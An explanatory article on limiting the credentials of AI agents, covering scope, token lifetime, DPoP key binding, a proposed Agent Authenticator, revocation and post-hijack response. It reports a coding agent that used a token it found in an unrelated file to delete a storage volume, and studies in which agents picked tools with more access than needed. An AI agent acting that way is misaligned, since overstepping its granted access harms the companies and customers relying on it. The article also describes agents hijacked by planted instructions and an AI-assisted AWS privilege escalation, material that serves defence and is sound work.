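Agents make it harder to grant only the access a task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that people value agents for their flexibility, which tempts developers to give them broad credentials at the start. Letting the model choose its own level of access does not work well either. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests in which 6 of 11 agents picked a tool with more access than they needed in over 30% of cases, although one with less access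 would have been enough.

Some services don't let users limit what a token can do. In April 2026, a coding agent at the startup PocketOS tried to fix a login problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, a hosting provider. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent searched the company's code and found a token in a file unrelated to its task. Someone had created the token only to manage domain names, but all of Railway's command-line tokens carried full permissions, so the agent could use it to delete the volume. The deletion caused a 30-hour crisis for PocketOS and its customers, with no attacker involved.

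A narrow token also offers little protection if a broader credential is available in the same environment. *If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials* (2026) warns that a code editor can forward the developer's own credentials into an agent's environment. The agent's access then depends on which programs the developer has open.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of narrowing agents' permissions, using 600 tasks for an imaginary company with six departments. Each task was labeled with the fewest permissions it needed out of 15, and Noyan weighted the permissions by risk. Limiting each agent to the permissions its department might ever need removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted total. Adding a small language model that read each task and predicted which permissions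 it needed raised this to 84.4%.

That second system also withheld a permission the task needed in 21% of the test cases, and the 84.4% includes permissions it removed by mistake. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should withhold a needed permission in fewer than 10% of cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 11% but granted more unnecessary access. The invoice agent is an easier case because it does the same job every morning, so a person can choose its permissions once.

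### The dispute over narrow scopes

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the usual case for least privilege. Giving an agent only the access its current task requires limits the harm it can do if an attacker hijacks it or it misbehaves on its own. Any further access should require explicit authorization.

When Anthropic rebuilt Managed Agents, it called narrow token scopes an obvious mitigation, but noted that this approach "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token" and that Claude keeps getting smarter.

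GitHub checks a token's permissions on its own servers, so a read-only token cannot change a file, however clever the model is. But whoever chooses the token's scope has to foresee everything an attacker could achieve by combining the permitted actions, and people make mistakes in doing this.

A break-in at an AWS customer supports Anthropic's point. Brucato and Clark (2026) reported the case for the security company Sysdig in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*. According to HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time*, the stolen credentials had limited permissions, but these included access to Lambda, the AWS service that runs small programs. Because the intruder could edit one of the customer's existing programs, they could in effect do whatever that program could do. They used AI to write new code for it, and that code created administrator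 keys. Underhill (2026) adds in *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes* that the intruder took over 19 AWS identities.

Even when the token stays outside the sandbox, a hijacked agent can ask the broker to use every permission the token has. Anthropic seems to accept this, judging by its products. *Beyond permission prompts* describes how the web version of Claude Code gives the sandbox a special credential for Git. A proxy outside the sandbox checks that the agent is sending changes only to the approved branch, then adds the real token. Anthropic also says that companies can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can change live data.

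It seems best to keep the token outside the sandbox where possible, and to limit its permissions either way. Permissions to edit code, change roles or create keys deserve particular scrutiny, since an attacker can often use them to gain other permissions.

### Lifetime

A credential's lifetime is how long it works before it expires or its owner replaces it. A short lifetime stops a thief who copies the credential once and tries to use it later, or sells it to someone who does. It doesn't limit what the thief can do while the credential still works.

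*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that time-limited tokens reduce exposure compared with persistent credentials. A credential stolen at a random moment in its lifetime has, on average, half that lifetime left. If replacing a key also disables the old one, a stolen key that is replaced every 90 days works for another 45 days on average. A stolen one-hour token works for another 30 minutes on average, which reduces the exposure by a factor of 2,160.

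The calculation changes if attacker code stays in the sandbox. Each time the sandbox receives a fresh token, the code can copy it. Over 10 days that means 240 one-hour tokens, and the attacker has access the whole time, just as with a 90-day key. If the attacker controls the sandbox for a time C, the total access averages C + L/2:

| Time the attacker controls the sandbox | Average access with a 90-day key | Average access with one-hour tokens |
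|---|---|---|
| Moments, enough for one copy | 45 days | 30 minutes |
| 10 days | 55 days | 10 days and 30 minutes |
| 1 year | 410 days | 365 days and 30 minutes |

The short lifetime shortens only the period after the company has shut the attacker out. While the attacker is still inside, it gains nothing.

Aqua Security, the company behind the security scanner Trivy, reports in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that attackers stole a privileged token in late February. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on March 1 but missed some, and the attackers used those to keep their access. OSV's vulnerability notice, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised*, adds that the team did not revoke everything at once, so the attackers could have used a token that still worked to copy the new secrets. On March 19, the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy.

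Even a short-lived token may give a fast thief enough time. The intruder in the Sysdig case became an administrator in eight minutes, and a one-hour token stolen at a random moment has at least eight minutes left 87% of the time. The administrator keys that the intruder created would have kept working after any such token expired.

### Binding a token to a key

A key-bound credential works only for a program that can also sign with a matching private key. Device Bound Session Credentials apply this to browser sessions. The equivalent for OAuth tokens is a 2023 standard known as DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession". Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, describe the process roughly like this:

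1. A program creates a key pair. When it requests a token, it sends its public key in a short signed message called a proof.
2. The login service issues a token tied to that public key.
3. For each later request, the program signs a new proof. This covers the web address, the type of request, the time, a unique identifier and a digest of the token.
4. The service checks that the proof is recent, fits the request and comes from the key to which the token is tied.

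A thief who finds only the token, perhaps in a log, cannot use it because they cannot sign a proof. Someone who also captures a proof can at most repeat a request of the same type to the same address for a short time. A service can refuse these repeated requests by recording the proof identifiers it has already received.

The protection depends on where the program keeps its private key. If the key is in an ordinary file in the sandbox, attacker code can copy it along with the token. A security chip prevents this copying, but attacker code can still get signatures from the chip, as with browser sessions. Fett and colleagues warn that the code can send new proofs to another machine while the program is online. It can also prepare proofs with future dates and copy them out, unless the service requires each proof to include an unpredictable value it recently issued.

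According to WorkOS, which sells login software, the social network Bluesky requires DPoP for every authorized request, and the Model Context Protocol recommends key-bound tokens. DPoP works only if the service supports it. The invoice agent's model API key and portal cookie are not OAuth tokens, so the company could not add DPoP to them on its own.

### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan proposed a broader design in November 2026, the Agent Authenticator, which uses DPoP as one of its parts. Its model is the passkey, a key pair that people use to log in instead of a password. An unattended agent cannot use an ordinary passkey, because a person has to confirm each login, for instance with a fingerprint. In Ganesan's design, a separate program called the authenticator holds keys for the agent and signs on its behalf:

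1. The authenticator creates a separate key for each service in secure hardware.
2. A person uses their own passkey to sign a mandate, which lists the services and actions the agent may use, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date.
3. When the agent wants to log in, the runtime (the harness that launched it) takes the destination from the live network connection. The model has no say in what address goes into the signature.
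4. The authenticator checks the request against the mandate. If the action is a risky one, it sends a summary to the person's own device, and the approval covers that action alone.
5. The service checks the signature, the mandate and any approval, and issues a short-lived token bound to the agent's key.

If planted instructions sent the invoice agent to a fake copy of the supplier's portal, the agent would have no key for that address, so the fake site would get nothing it could use on the real one. On the real portal, the mandate could let the agent read orders but require an employee's approval to place one. The approval requirement is probably the most useful part of the design, because the employee approves by pressing a button on their phone, which the fake viewer cannot do.

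Nobody has fully implemented the design, so nobody has measured its speed, ease of use or effectiveness in practice. Ganesan judges that it would have blocked three of the five incidents on his list and contained the other two, but he bases this on reports of the incidents. The security analysis is also informal.

Ganesan also describes several weaknesses. Most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program requested a signature, so the authenticator signs only for programs it launched. It recognizes them by tracing which program started which, but an attacker with administrator rights can defeat this check. The check may also fail to stop the fake viewer, because the agent itself starts the viewer. People may approve requests without reading them, services and login providers would have to accept the new signatures, and everyone would have to trust the hardware makers. An attacker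 could still misuse anything the mandate allows.

### Revocation

Revoking a credential makes the service stop accepting it before it expires, which disables every copy. It does not undo what the thief has already done or remove other access the thief has set up, such as an extra SSH key. It also depends on someone noticing the theft, and the thieves who took METR's model key had three weeks to use it.

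Revocation is easier when each sandbox has its own credential. If ten agents share a key, revoking it stops all ten, so people may hesitate to revoke it. Claude Cowork's desktop design avoids this problem by giving the virtual machine a token with reduced permissions for that session only. Anthropic says this token can be revoked separately from the user's own credentials, so stopping a suspicious session need not log the user out. A thief who copied the token would get only the session's permissions, but an attacker's code running inside the virtual machine could still use them while the session lasted.

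Cowork has since moved much of its work to the cloud. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, tasks run on the company's servers in a temporary environment that Anthropic removes when the session ends. On individual plans, tasks started on users' own computers before October 6 still run there. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* says that connectors, which link Claude to services such as email, stay linked across sessions. Removing the environment does not disconnect them, so someone who suspects a hijack should do that separately.

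### After a suspected hijack

OpenAI advises developers to revoke credentials immediately if they suspect exposure. That is usually right, but some malware is now designed to do damage when a credential is revoked. Marinho's *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (2026) describes a worm that spread in August through keyv and other JavaScript packages. The worm stole credentials and installed a program that checked every 60 seconds whether the stolen GitHub token still worked. Once the token failed, the program would run a command that the attacker could change remotely. Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* reports a similar case in which revoking the token first would have erased a developer's home folder.

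Marinho recommends first disconnecting the machine from the network but leaving it on, then copying the evidence, removing the malware, revoking the credentials and checking how the thief used them. Disconnecting is safe with this worm because its trap cannot trigger without a reply from GitHub.

With a disposable sandbox, the company can move faster, since it has no need to clean a machine that it will replace. After an attack on the invoice agent, it could take these steps:

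1. Cut off the virtual machine's network, including any broker, and save a copy of its disk and memory as evidence. Keep the agent from starting again.
2. From a clean computer, revoke every credential the virtual machine could read, at each service. Issuing a new key is not enough if the old one still works.
3. Change the saved passwords and then sign out every browser session. In the opposite order, a thief with the password could log in again between the two steps.
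4. Once all the old credentials are dead, create new ones and give them only to a new virtual machine. The Trivy team's experience shows the danger of letting the two sets overlap.
5. Check each service's records for activity since the bad invoice arrived, and look for keys, users or forwarding rules that the thief added.

A company may have little evidence from a virtual machine, because isolation can hide the virtual machine's activity from security software on the host. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* tells companies to account for this before they adopt Cowork. A company that runs its own sandboxes can send their logs to another machine as events happen, so that an attacker's code cannot erase them. For Cowork, administrators on business plans can stream events to their monitoring tools.

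Records from the services are harder to tamper with, but requests that attacker code sent through the agent's browser will look like the agent's own. Someone has to compare the recorded requests with the work the agent was assigned at the time.

### Limits for the invoice agent's secrets

If the company left all seven secrets in the virtual machine, it could still limit each one. The table gives sensible targets, though some services may not offer them:

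| Secret | Scope | Lifetime | Revocation step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model API key | A workspace with no other files and a low spending limit | 90 days at most | Delete the key at the provider and check recent usage |
| Webmail session | A mailbox that receives only invoices, without permission to send | One working day | Sign out everywhere and remove unfamiliar forwarding rules |
| Supplier-portal session | An account that can view orders but not place them | One working day | Sign out everywhere and check recent orders and the delivery address |
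| Webmail password | The same invoice mailbox | Until someone changes it, so better deleted from the browser | Change it from a clean computer, then sign out everywhere |
| Supplier-portal password | The same view-only account | Until someone changes it, so better deleted from the browser | Change it from a clean computer, then sign out everywhere |
| SSH key | Adding files to one folder, from the virtual machine's address only | One month, and available for only a few minutes each morning | Remove the public key, close open connections and look for added keys |
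| Cloud access key | Adding files to the invoice archive | One hour, by using temporary credentials instead | Disable the key, block temporary credentials made with it and look for new keys |

Temporary cloud credentials should come from a program outside the virtual machine, so that the agent never holds the long-lived key used to request them.

With these limits, the fake viewer's maker could read invoices and orders, spend the rest of the model budget and add junk to the archive. The SSH key would still let the viewer put a false record among the finished ones, and the accounting staff might pay it, so someone should check new bank details by phone before any payment.

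The separate mailbox is probably the most valuable change in the table, and most companies could set one up in minutes. Password-reset links for the company's other accounts would go elsewhere, so a thief who got into the mailbox could not use it to take over those accounts.
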